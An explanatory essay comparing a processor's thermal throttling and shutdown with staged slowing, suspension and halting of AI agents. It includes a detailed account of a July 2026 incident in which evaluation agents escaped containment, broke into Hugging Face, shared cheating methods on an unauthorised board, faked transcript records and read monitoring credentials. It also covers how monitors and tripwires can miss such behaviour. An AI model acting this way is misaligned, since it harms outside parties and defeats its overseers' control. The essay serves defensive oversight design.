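# Slowing, suspending and halting AI systems in stages, on the model of a processor's overheating protection

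## How an overheating processor slows down and then shuts off

Thermal throttling slows a computer processor when it gets too hot, so that it gives off less heat and can keep working. Processors that throttle usually also have a cutoff, which stops them if the temperature keeps rising. Each response has a trip point, a preset value of a measured signal at which the response starts. The processor slows but keeps its working data at the lower trip point, called the first threshold. At the higher one, the second threshold, it stops completely and must be restarted before it can run again.

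People who run AI systems have a similar range of responses. An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop and lets act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. If an agent misbehaves or uses far more computing than it should, its operator can slow it, suspend it so that it can resume later, or halt it so that it has to be started afresh. A processor's overheating protection is an appealing pattern for this sequence because it has worked for a quarter of a century and processor makers have documented it closely. Whether the pattern suits AI systems depends on how the hardware works and what its designers wanted it to do.

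### Clock, cache and heat

A processor works in small steps timed by its clock, an electrical signal that switches between high and low billions of times a second in a modern chip. On each tick, the storage elements across the chip take on their next values together. Even a simple instruction, such as adding two numbers, takes several ticks. The processor described in *Data processor with circuit for regulating instruction throughput and method of operation*, a Motorola patent application (Alexander and Kuttanna, 1998), handles an instruction in five stages: it fetches the instruction, decodes it, dispatches it to the circuit that can carry it out, executes it and records the result. Several instructions are usually in progress at once, each at a different stage. If the clock stops, the circuits hold their values, and the work resumes when the clock restarts.

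A processor's cache is a small memory on the chip that holds its cached context, which consists of copies of recently used instructions and data. Fetching an instruction from main memory can take tens to hundreds of times longer than fetching it from the cache. When the cache loses power, it loses these copies. The processor can still run without them, but it has to fetch everything again, and it loses any result it had not yet copied back to main memory unless the system saved it first.

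All this switching turns electricity into heat. Intel's *Pentium 4 Processor Thermal Design Guide* gives the relation as P = C·V²·F, where P is power, C is capacitance (roughly, how much charge the circuits must move), V is voltage and F is the clock's frequency. Halving the frequency halves the power, and halving the voltage as well would cut it to an eighth of the original. Stopping the clock on a Pentium 4 leaves only a few watts, because transistors leak current even when idle and a few parts of the chip have to stay on.

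Heat leaves the processor through a metal block called a heat sink, which usually has a fan on top. When the processor produces heat faster than the heat sink can remove it, the processor gets hotter, and above its rated temperature it may no longer compute correctly.

### The cutoff came first

Intel introduced the shutdown threshold before the slowdown threshold. *Power and Thermal Management*, a chapter of Intel's manual for programmers, explains that the P6 family of processors, which includes the Pentium III, had only what Intel calls a catastrophic shutdown detector. Intel set the detector's temperature at the factory, and users could not turn it off. When the core reached that temperature, execution halted until the next reset. The Pentium 4 and its contemporaries, the Xeon and the Pentium M, kept this detector and added a second sensor, calibrated to slow the chip down at a lower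 temperature.

For Tom's Hardware's *Hot Spot*, testers pulled the heat sinks off running processors. A Pentium III, which had only the cutoff, hung after a few seconds. It worked again once they had refitted the heat sink and rebooted, although Tom's Hardware pointed out that a user could have lost data. A Pentium 4 running the game *Quake 3* slowed down badly but never stopped, and it returned to full speed when they put the heat sink back. An AMD Athlon with no thermal protection burned out in less than a second. The older cutoff was enough to save the chip, and adding the lower threshold saved the user's work too.

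Intel also had a commercial reason to make its processors slow down when they overheat. *Managing the Impact of Increasing Microprocessor Power Consumption* (Gunther, Binns and colleagues, 2001), a paper by Intel engineers on the Pentium 4, reports that the maximum power of Intel's processors had been more than doubling every four years, and that the cost of a cooling system rose faster than the heat it could remove. On a typical Intel processor from 1996 onwards, an artificial program written to use as much power as possible drew 20% more than the heaviest stretch of a real application. A computer maker that designed its cooling for the artificial program was paying for capacity that customers would almost never use.

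With a throttle in the chip, the maker could size the cooling for demanding real programs and rely on the throttle for the rare times when the chip produced more heat. Gunther and colleagues report that this lowered the cooling requirement by 40% without a slowdown that users would notice. This reduction depends on the throttle almost never activating. Intel warned computer makers that a system with too little cooling could throttle often, and that one with far too little could overheat despite throttling and shut off.

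Intel's documents differ on whether the two thresholds share a sensor. The manual describes separate sensors, but according to the design guide, a single sensor serves both, and the chip's other thermal diode only lets outside equipment follow long-term trends. This is worth settling for anyone copying the design, because one wrong reading from a shared sensor, whether caused by a fault or an attacker, can disable both protections.

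### The Pentium 4 throttle, step by step

A diode in the silicon senses the processor's temperature. When a constant current flows through the diode, the voltage across it depends on the temperature. A comparator checks that voltage against a reference and outputs one of two signals, hot or not hot. The throttle uses only this signal. Gunther and colleagues did not need a reading in degrees because they only had to detect one temperature, just below the specified maximum.

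The team chose the diode's position carefully because heat spreads poorly through silicon. One corner of a chip can be over its temperature limit while another is well below it, and the hottest spot can move when the user switches programs. The team simulated the temperature across the chip, and they stress the need to check such maps against measurements taken under several kinds of application. They placed the sensor at the hottest spot and allowed a margin in the trip temperature so that no other spot could pass the limit while the sensor still read "not hot". Electrical noise could also make the comparator wrongly signal "hot" or "not hot", so they built in corrections.

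Earlier computers measured the temperature from outside the chip, which is too slow. According to Intel's guide, a processor in ordinary use can heat up by more than 50 °C per second. At that rate, an external monitor that averages its readings and reports eight times a second lags the actual temperature by about 4.5 °C, and the chip heats up by 50 °C in the second a fan needs to get up to speed.

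When the comparator indicates that the chip is too hot, control logic sends the processor core a high-priority internal stop-clock request. The clock to most of the chip stops, and power drops to a small fraction of the maximum, typically much less than a microsecond after the request. Within a few microseconds the clock starts again and the program continues. If the chip is still too hot, the control logic pauses the clock again, repeating this until the temperature has dropped.

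The duty cycle is the share of time for which the clock runs. According to Intel, each pause lasts a fixed time, about 3 microseconds, and the running time between pauses varies. Running for 1 microsecond between 3-microsecond pauses gives a duty cycle of 25%, and running for 21 microseconds gives 87.5%. Performance falls in about the same proportion as power, because the program makes no progress while the clock is stopped.

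Once the Pentium 4 starts throttling, it keeps throttling until it has cooled to about 1 °C below the trip point. This is called hysteresis, where the condition for ending a response is stricter than the condition for starting it. Without it, a chip right at its trip point would repeatedly switch the throttle on and off.

Gunther and colleagues judged possible throttling mechanisms by three requirements. The mechanism had to react within hundreds of microseconds, since a much slower response might let the chip get hot enough to make errors. It had to be efficient, meaning that a 10% loss of performance should cut power by 10%. It also had to add little chip area, testing effort, risk or disturbance to the rest of the computer. Stopping the clock did well on this last requirement because the processor already had the circuitry. Laptops had long slowed their processors through a stop-clock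 pin to save battery or keep cool. The new part was putting the sensor and control logic on the same chip, so that throttling needed no outside hardware or software.

Software can still find out what happened. An output pin shows whether the sensor reads hot, and the processor can raise an interrupt (a signal that makes it break off and run designated code) each time the reading changes. The hardware also sets a "sticky" status bit the first time the chip reaches its trip point, and the bit stays set until software clears it or the processor resets. A technician can read that bit weeks later and learn that the cooling has got worse, even if no user noticed a slowdown.

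The throttle was off when a Pentium 4 powered up because Intel wanted compatibility with older processors that had no throttle. Intel required the computer's startup firmware to switch it on and, in its manual, forbade operating systems and applications from switching it off again. By contrast, O'Reilly's *The Thermal Monitoring Facilities* describes the cutoff as always enabled and not programmable.

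### What stays alive during a pause

The stop-clock request pauses only part of the chip. The circuits that recognise interrupts keep running, and so do those that handle snooping, the checks that keep the processor's cache consistent with main memory. These checks are needed because other devices in the computer read and write main memory on their own, so the cache may hold data newer than what a device reads or older than what it has just written. A paused Pentium 4 still responds to these checks, so the rest of the machine can keep working.

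Computer makers have standard names for these states in the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), through which an operating system controls a machine's power. The standard's chapter *Processor Power States*, published by the UEFI Forum, numbers them by depth. In C0 the processor executes instructions, even if it is throttled. In C1 it executes no instructions but keeps the contents of its caches, and it wakes so quickly that the operating system can ignore the delay. C2 saves more power but takes longer to leave. The processor still keeps its cache contents in C2, and it monitors memory traffic (snoops) to keep them consistent.

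The guarantee weakens in C3. Gunther and colleagues write that the cached context may be lost. The UEFI Forum specifies more exactly, in its current text, that the caches keep their contents but the processor no longer has to snoop, so another device could change main memory and leave a stale copy in the cache. The operating system must either keep other devices from writing to memory or, on a machine with several processors, flush the caches first, which means copying their contents out and emptying them. No data is lost if it does this properly. After a flush, the processor wakes up with an empty cache and has to fill it again.

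A stop-clock pause corresponds to C2 in Gunther and colleagues' mapping, so the Pentium 4's designers had picked a pause shallow enough to leave the caches alone and end in microseconds. Programs mostly cannot detect the pause, but Intel's guide describes one exception. Certain operating systems measured the processor's speed at startup by timing a loop of instructions, and if the throttle was active at that moment, they got a wrong answer and kept using it. Intel's remedy was to leave the throttle off until the operating system had finished starting.

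### Other ways to slow a chip

A processor can be throttled without changing its clock. In the processor that Alexander and Kuttanna describe, a user or the operating system writes a number into a register, and the chip waits that many clock cycles between fetches from the instruction cache. The larger the number, the more the chip slows. The clock keeps running and instructions already inside the chip are completed, but fewer new ones enter, and idle execution circuits power down automatically. This design limits the intake of new work, whereas Intel's pauses everything at once.

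With the Pentium M, Intel soon introduced a second method, Thermal Monitor 2, which lowers the frequency and the voltage together. According to *Power and Thermal Management*, this gives more performance than pausing the clock for the same cut in power. Pausing the clock reduces performance and power in equal proportion, which was the 2001 team's ideal, but lowering the voltage as well reduces power further, because power depends on the square of the voltage (P = C·V²·F).

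Current Intel processors use both methods in order. The May datasheet for the Core Series 3 processors (Intel, 2026) describes a throttle that starts by lowering frequency and voltage. The processor lowers frequency before voltage and raises voltage before frequency, so it never runs faster than its voltage supports. It keeps executing instructions except for a brief halt at each frequency change. If software requests a higher speed while the chip is hot, the processor delays the change until the overheating ends, but it accepts requests for a speed lower than the one it has chosen.

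If frequency and voltage are already at their minimum and the chip is still too hot, the processor begins pausing its clocks, running them for 8 microseconds and stopping them for 24 in each 32-microsecond period. Intel fixes this ratio at the factory. A timer provides hysteresis, so the pauses end only when the temperature has dropped below the maximum and the timer has run out. Snooping and interrupt handling continue normally during the pauses. The processor can also throttle individual cores, or small groups of them, separately, so that one hot spot doesn't slow the whole chip.

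The rules on who may interfere with the throttle have tightened since 2001, and it is now always on. Intel sets the maximum temperature at the factory. Users cannot change it, but they can enter an offset, which the processor subtracts from the maximum. A computer maker can therefore make the throttle start at a lower temperature but not a higher one. Intel also states that the throttle is no substitute for cooling that can handle the processor's base power.

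The cutoff remains as a backup to the throttle. In the same datasheet, Intel says that the processor stops all execution above approximately 125 °C; on the Pentium 4 the figure was about 135 °C. The company explains that the cutoff is far above normal operating temperatures to avoid false trips, meaning protective responses that start when nothing is wrong. False trips are much more harmful at the cutoff, where they shut down the machine and lose any unsaved work, than at the throttle, where they cause a brief slowdown that most users would never notice.

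### The operating system's own ladder

The chip on its own can only slow down or stop. The operating system provides the stages in between, using its own list of trip points for each region of the machine. Microsoft's *ACPI-defined devices* lists those that Windows uses. At the `_PSV` temperature, the system starts passive cooling, usually by throttling, although Windows can also idle some processor cores completely and let the others run. At `_HOT` it hibernates, saving the contents of memory to disk before turning the machine off. At `_CRT` it shuts down. The FreeBSD manual page *acpi thermal.4* lists a further trip point, `_CR3`, at which the system suspends to RAM, stopping the processor but keeping main memory powered so that work can resume quickly.

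The intermediate stages take time, and an overheating machine may not have much. According to Microsoft's *Thermal user experience*, Windows hibernates at the critical temperature, or shuts down if hibernation isn't available. It usually finishes within one second and gives applications no notice, so they can't save anything. A hardware fail-safe cuts the power immediately at a slightly higher temperature, which the machine can reach before hibernation is complete. Microsoft's answer is to choose the critical temperature so that this seldom happens.

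Restarting needs its own, lower temperature threshold because booting generates heat. In Microsoft's example, a machine warms by 5 °C while booting and has its fail-safe at 40 °C, so the firmware should not let it start above 35 °C. The firmware has to make this check because Windows' thermal management is not running yet.

### A worked example

A short formula shows when slowing is enough and when only the cutoff will do. Once a chip's temperature has settled,

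T = Ta + R·P·d

where Ta is the temperature of the air around the cooler, R is the thermal resistance (how many degrees the chip warms for each watt it has to get rid of), P is its power at full speed and d is the duty cycle. The formula ignores leakage. It is a rearrangement of the one that computer makers use to choose a heat sink. In Intel's illustration, a 90-watt processor whose case may reach 70 °C in 38 °C air needs a cooler with a resistance of (70 − 38) / 90, or about 0.36 °C per watt.

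The figures that follow are invented, except for the air temperature and the cutoff. The chip draws 130 W in air at 40 °C, the highest temperature Intel recommended inside the case for most boxed Pentium 4 processors. The throttle starts at 100 °C and runs the clock at 25% duty. The cutoff is at 125 °C, as in the 2026 datasheet.

| State of the cooling | R (°C per watt) | Settles at, full speed | Settles at, 25% duty |
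|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.4 | 92 °C | 53 °C |
| Fan failed | 1 | 170 °C | 72.5 °C |
| Heat sink detached | 5 | 690 °C | 202.5 °C |

The chip never reaches its first threshold while the cooling works. If the fan fails, running at full speed would heat the chip towards 170 °C, far beyond the cutoff, while running at 25% duty would let it settle at 72.5 °C. The throttle switches between the two, so the chip heats to 100 °C, slows down, cools by a degree or so, speeds up and heats again. Staying near 100 °C limits it to an average of 60 W, which is 46% of full power, so the throttle is active about 72% of the time and the user gets a little under half the normal performance. The machine is slow but still usable, and somebody can replace the fan.

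The chip runs faster on the same 60 W if it lowers its frequency and voltage instead of pausing its clock. If voltage can fall in proportion to frequency, power falls with the cube of the speed, so the chip keeps about 77% of its speed on 46% of the power. This is a good reason for Intel to lower frequency and voltage first and pause the clock only if that isn't enough.

With the heat sink detached, the formula gives 690 °C at full speed, which means only that the chip would be destroyed before getting that hot. At 25% duty, the most the throttle can do, the formula gives about 202 °C, so the temperature still climbs past 125 °C and only the cutoff protects the chip. A somewhat stronger throttle would not be safe either. At 12.5% duty the formula gives 121 °C, just inside the limit, but it neglects leakage, and 3 W during each pause would add about 13 degrees and push the chip over the limit.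 With the failed fan, the same 3 W would add only about 2 degrees at 25% duty.

This seems to contradict the test in which a Pentium 4 kept running after losing its heat sink. Tom's Hardware measured a surface temperature of 29 °C in that test, but that is hard to reconcile with a chip hot enough to throttle, and the slowdown and recovery are better evidence than the thermometer reading. The most likely explanation is that the Pentium 4 in the test drew much less than 130 W. At 65 W, with everything else in the example unchanged, the chip settles at about 121 °C at 25% duty. That is below the Pentium 4's cutoff of roughly 135 °C, so the chip keeps running.

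## Whether AI misbehaviour can be treated like heat

Slowing an overheating processor works because of five facts about heat. A chip produces more heat when it does more work, and the heat builds up gradually enough for the throttle to act in time. A sensor measures the temperature directly, and the chip cools once it does less work. Heat also involves no strategic behaviour, so a throttled chip does not try to evade its sensor.

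Runaway compute use is the AI problem most like heat. An agent gets stuck in a loop, runs up an enormous bill or starts far too many sub-agents (agents that work on parts of its task). Harmful actions, such as deleting a database, publishing a password or breaking into somebody else's computer, are a different kind of problem.

| Condition | Runaway compute use | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with activity | Yes, roughly in proportion | Only if many actions each carry a small risk |
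| Builds up gradually | Usually, though sub-agents can multiply fast | Sometimes, but one command can do all the damage |
| Open to direct measurement | Yes, from usage meters | No, someone has to infer it from behaviour |
| Reverses when activity falls | The rate of spending does, the bill doesn't | Rarely |
| Free of strategy | Normally | Not a safe assumption |

### Runaway compute use

Slowing an agent caught in a loop is very similar to slowing a processor whose fan has failed. A hypothetical agent spending $2 a minute in a loop would spend $960 if nobody noticed for eight hours overnight. At 5% of its normal speed, it would spend $48 in the same time, and someone could fix the loop in the morning and let the agent carry on.

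The comparison with heat fails for spending, because money already spent does not dissipate. An operator therefore needs to cap total spending as well as the rate. The operator also needs to cap the number of sub-agents, because slowing them only delays their growth. If every agent starts one more each minute, a single agent becomes 1,024 in ten minutes, and slowing each agent to 5% of its normal speed only extends that to 200 minutes.

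### Harmful actions

An incident from July 2026 shows in unusual detail how poorly harmful actions fit the pattern. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Agents running on those models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were after the solutions to the exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of that AI testing organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

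Whether the agents misbehaved seems to have depended less on how busy they were than on how stuck they were. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where the agents shared ways to cheat. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. Slowing an agent doesn't make an impossible task solvable, so the agent just takes longer to start cheating.

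Pausing didn't correct the behaviour either. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during weeks when agents were already using an earlier message board, and the company's review found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Unlike an overheated chip, which works as it did before once it has cooled, a model that has learned bad behaviour still has it after a pause.

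Both companies had trouble with measurement, although they had plenty of alarms. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and nobody put them together in time. Unlike a temperature sensor's readings, these signals had to be interpreted.

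The evidence on strategy is the most worrying. METR found that agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had obtained each answer, so they put a great deal of work into faking or deleting parts of the record. Some of the faking succeeded, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may be compatible, since a log can accurately record a disguised command. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to fool human reviewers.

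OpenAI's review also found that, during training, the models probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing or not working properly. If a throttle slows a tool, an agent might think the tool is broken and start looking for another route.

### How much slowing buys

A simple model shows when slowing is worth the trouble:

expected harm before intervention = action rate × response time × chance that an action is harmful × harm per action

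The response time is the time between the alert and intervention by a person or software. Slowing an AI system changes only its action rate, much as throttling a processor changes only the duty cycle in its temperature formula.

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions a minute and a reviewer needs 10 minutes to investigate an alert (these figures are also invented). The agent takes 600 actions before the reviewer finishes, or 30 if it is slowed to 5% speed. If one action in 1,000 does $500 of damage, slowing the agent reduces the expected damage during the review from $300 to $15 while letting it keep working.

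The gain is this large only when each action is unlikely to be harmful. A disaster such as publishing a customer database needs to happen only once, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of *n* actions is harmful. This is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for a single action. If p is one in 1,000, slowing to 5% speed cuts the chance of disaster from 45% to 3%. If p is one in ten, it cuts the chance only from almost 100% to 96%.

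Now suppose the next action is the irreversible one. It is 1 second away at full speed and 20 seconds away at 5% speed, but the reviewer still needs 10 minutes. To delay the action that long, the operator would have to slow the agent to less than one action every 10 minutes, a six-hundredth of its normal speed, which is effectively suspension. So if the next action may be irreversible and seriously harmful, the operator should skip the slow stage and suspend the agent at once.

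Operators seldom know what an agent will do next, so they have to judge the risk by what it could do with the access it has. Slowing is a reasonable first response for an agent that can only edit a draft, but operators should suspend an agent that holds the credentials for a payment system as soon as they have real reason to suspect it.

The Hugging Face attack gives a real action rate to compare with the invented one. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's forensic summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of 2.7 a minute. Even on the busiest day, for which noze gives 7,677 actions, the average was 5.3. The attack therefore ran at about the speed of the slowed agent in the example. The true rate must have been higher, because investigators could count only the actions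 they recovered, but slowing an agent to three actions a minute clearly does not guarantee safety.

The same figures are also the best argument for slowing. The attack needed thousands of actions, and slowing lengthens a long chain of steps in proportion, so at a twentieth of the speed, four and a half days become 90. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Slowing would have stretched that to nearly 11 days, provided it also reached any programs the agents had left running, but the extra time would help only if someone used it to respond.

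### What each stage could have prevented in July 2026

Most of the dates and UTC times below come from OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's own timeline, as relayed by Schneier and noze, shows when the attack on the company ended.

| Date | What the agents did | How the companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service and scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
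| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it went down | OpenAI took it offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut network access; the last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03; responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
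| 20 July | | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and blocked the evaluation |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model involved |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. At that point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose model it was. According to Willison, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the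 following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Slowing the agents on 27 June would probably have prevented the overload of 4 July, the one part of the incident that behaved like heat. But it might also have made matters worse by keeping the compromise hidden for longer, because responders were repairing the outage when they discovered how far the agents had got into the service.

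Suspending the evaluation on 27 June would have stopped those agents two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and would have delayed only an internal test that no customer depended on. This was the best chance to prevent the break-in. Responders already had enough evidence to act, because they had connected the scanning to the evaluation and knew that agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

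OpenAI imposed a kind of suspension on 5 July but lifted it too soon. The company closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the evaluations two days later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and within about a day of the restart agents were on the internet again. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that relaxing containment before dealing with the threat returns everyone to the original situation. The paper is about far larger catastrophes, but the events of 5 to 8 July closely match its warning.

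Halting the model on 5 July, instead of on 25 July as OpenAI eventually did, would very likely also have prevented the breach, but it would have been harder to justify at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that even after the attack on Hugging Face, the company at first saw a security problem and only later understood that the models were resorting to misconduct to solve hard tasks. Responders didn't need that diagnosis to keep the evaluations suspended until they could explain the agents' behaviour.

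On 19 July the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for its most serious alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule the pause would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

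Slowing the agents to 5% at 12:03 might also have protected the secrets, since the 160 minutes of work that led up to them would have taken 53 hours. But it is a bad idea to leave agents running at any speed when they are about to obtain the monitoring system's credentials.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it expanded that monitoring after studying this incident. Coverage has grown. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

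### Slowing first or stopping at once

The case for stages is strongest where an agent has commitments that somebody must look after. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a control framework developed at the bank Barclays, gives the example of a trading agent. If an operator kills it mid-task, the bank may be left with positions it hasn't hedged (covered against a loss). The framework starts with closer monitoring, then blocks new plans while letting current tasks finish, then removes tools, then moves the agent into an isolated environment where its tools return simulated results. It terminates the agent only as a last resort.

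Suspending a trading agent leaves the same positions unhedged, and so may slowing it if the market moves quickly. The bank is protected if a person or a simpler program can take over the positions, which also makes an immediate stop much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues' tests don't settle the matter, because none of them compared a staged response with an immediate stop. They compared MI9 with other monitoring set-ups, using 1,033 scenarios that were all written by a language model. MI9 detected nearly all the violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts as they happened.

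Stages also reduce the harm from false trips, as they do in a processor, because a needless slowdown usually does less harm than a needless stop. Wang and colleagues argue that halting legitimate work by mistake is often more harmful than missing an occasional violation. That may be true of routine work at a bank, but it was plainly untrue of the ExploitGym runs, where a false stop meant a late test result and a missed violation reached another company's servers. The right first stage for an agent therefore depends on how these two harms compare for that agent.

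Defenders of staged responses also point out that a mild response gives people time to work out what is wrong. Suspension gives them more time, since a suspended agent can do no further harm while they investigate, but they learn nothing new from watching it. Isolating the agent with simulated tools lets them keep learning from its behaviour, as long as it doesn't detect that the results are fake.

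An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone has read the alert, and people who would rather stop it at once usually give this as their first reason. This is a reason to make the response automatic, but software can slow an agent as quickly as it can stop one. The agent's speed favours stopping over slowing only when a few actions are enough to do the harm.

A more serious worry is that a strategic system could infer from a visible slowdown that someone has noticed what it is doing. It could then hide its tracks, or hurry to do the worst thing it can before the next stage. The agents in the ExploitGym runs put great effort into dealing with a check that didn't exist, so it would be rash to assume that a capable model will ignore a real one. A slowed agent has fewer chances to act on the warning, but by the argument about the next action, it may need only one. Operators should therefore skip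 the slow stage if they have good reason to suspect deliberate evasion.

Gruetzemacher prescribes graduated escalation against an AI system that is working against its operators, but his reasoning supports suspending a single agent early and resuming it late. He graduates the steps because the later ones, such as shutting down networks or power supplies, would hurt huge numbers of people, whereas an operator can suspend a single agent without harming anyone else. Isolating the suspect system is already among his first steps, and he wants each step to stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For accidental loss of control, he prescribes automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset. These suit runaway compute use well. He adds that a compromised breaker should leave the system disconnected.

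The last objection to stages is that once an agent has been slowed, its operators feel they have dealt with the alarm and turn to other things. In the worked example, the twentyfold gain disappears if the reviewer takes 200 minutes instead of 10, because the slowed agent then gets through the same 600 actions. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation run on without slowing it, and didn't look again until the outage forced them to eight days later. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced after the breach, would require AI companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Operators could still throttle a model and then forget to review it.

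OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a deadline, and the company is working on software to terminate an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond. The slow stage can have a deadline too, with the software suspending the agent unless someone has looked at it and cleared it within a fixed time.

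## Choosing what to measure and where to set the thresholds

A slow stage with a deadline still needs a signal to start it. Operators of AI agents can choose from at least six, and each misses some problems.

| Signal | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and token use | Loops and multiplying sub-agents | Harm that takes little computing |
| Spending | Runaway bills | Harm that costs nothing, and charges that arrive late |
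| Rate and type of tool calls | A sudden change in how the agent works | Harmful use of an ordinary tool at an ordinary pace |
| Refused permissions | Attempts to go beyond the agent's access | Anything its access already allows |
| Unusual network traffic | Connections and transfers the task doesn't need | Harm done locally or through approved services |
| A monitoring model's suspicion score | Actions that look wrong only in context | Whatever the monitoring model misjudges |

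Usage meters require little computation, and their readings are hard to dispute. If an agent usually finishes a task in 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and has now used five million, it is probably stuck. But usage meters are nearly useless for detecting harmful actions, because a command that deletes a database uses about as many tokens as one that lists its contents.

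The type of tool call usually matters more than the rate. A travel-booking agent that opens a shell is suspicious even if it does so only once a day. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes several measures that operators can compute from an agent's logs, including how often the agent acts outside its role.

A refused permission often means only that someone misconfigured the access, so what the agent does next is more informative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit an authorisation error and began searching files for other credentials. This signal also depends on tight permissions, since an agent that is allowed to do everything is never refused.

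Network monitoring can catch an agent reaching outside its environment. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, set a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. OpenAI is also adding tripwires to its research network. These are decoys, such as fake passwords, that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. They should cause very few false trips, but they give no warning about an agent that never comes across them.

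A monitoring model reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and scores how suspicious they are. It can take context into account, such as whether the user asked the agent to delete something. Such monitoring catches much misbehaviour but is not reliable enough to use alone. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties it relies on are weakening. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use, even though OpenAI runs lightweight detectors on every token and sends only what they flag to investigators that need more computing.

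### Placing and tuning the sensor

Gunther and colleagues warned that the hottest spot on a chip can move when the workload changes, and OpenAI ran into the same problem in July 2026. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the hacking evaluations from which the agents escaped.

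Within a single agent, the hot spot is usually where actions take effect. The runtime, the software that passes the model's actions to tools and can refuse or delay them, is therefore a good place for a sensor. An agent that issues refunds, for example, needs a meter on the refund tool. Sub-agents need a shared meter, because a hundred of them can each stay just under a $1 limit and together spend nearly $100.

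A spending limit needs a safety margin, just as a chip's trip point does. Suppose an agent must never spend more than $100 and can spend $5 a minute (figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named). Charges reach the meter five minutes late, suspending the agent takes another minute, and in-flight actions, those already sent but not yet finished, can add $5. The operator has to suspend the agent when the meter reads $65, because the final total could be $35 higher.

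Averaging a signal over time prevents false trips from short bursts, but it delays the response. Suppose an agent normally makes 10 tool calls a minute and the alarm threshold is 30. When the agent opens a new project, it makes 60 calls in one minute, which trips an alarm based on single minutes. Averaged over ten minutes, the rate is only 15 calls a minute, so the alarm doesn't trip. But if the agent gets stuck in a loop at 60 calls a minute, the ten-minute average takes four minutes to reach 30, by which time the agent has made 240 calls. An operator can use both windows, with a higher threshold for the short one. Averaging doesn't help with an action that does all its damage at once, since one deletion among a thousand harmless calls barely moves the average.

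Hysteresis is harder to carry over from chips to agents, because a chip stays hot for a while after it slows down, whereas an agent's call rate drops as soon as the runtime slows it. Suppose the runtime slows the looping agent to 5% of its speed and restores full speed when the rate drops below 10 calls a minute. Slowing cuts the rate from 60 calls a minute to 3, so the agent meets the condition almost at once and returns to full speed, still in its loop.

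Ending the slow stage should depend on a signal that the throttle doesn't change, such as the share of calls that repeat an earlier call. The runtime could start slowing the agent when half of its last 100 calls are repeats, and return it to full speed only when fewer than a tenth are. At 3 calls a minute, replacing all 100 calls takes about half an hour, which also prevents rapid switching. With a suspicion score, the stage might start at 0.8 and end below 0.5, but a period of low scores is weak evidence that an agent has become safe, so a reviewer should also have to approve the return to full speed.

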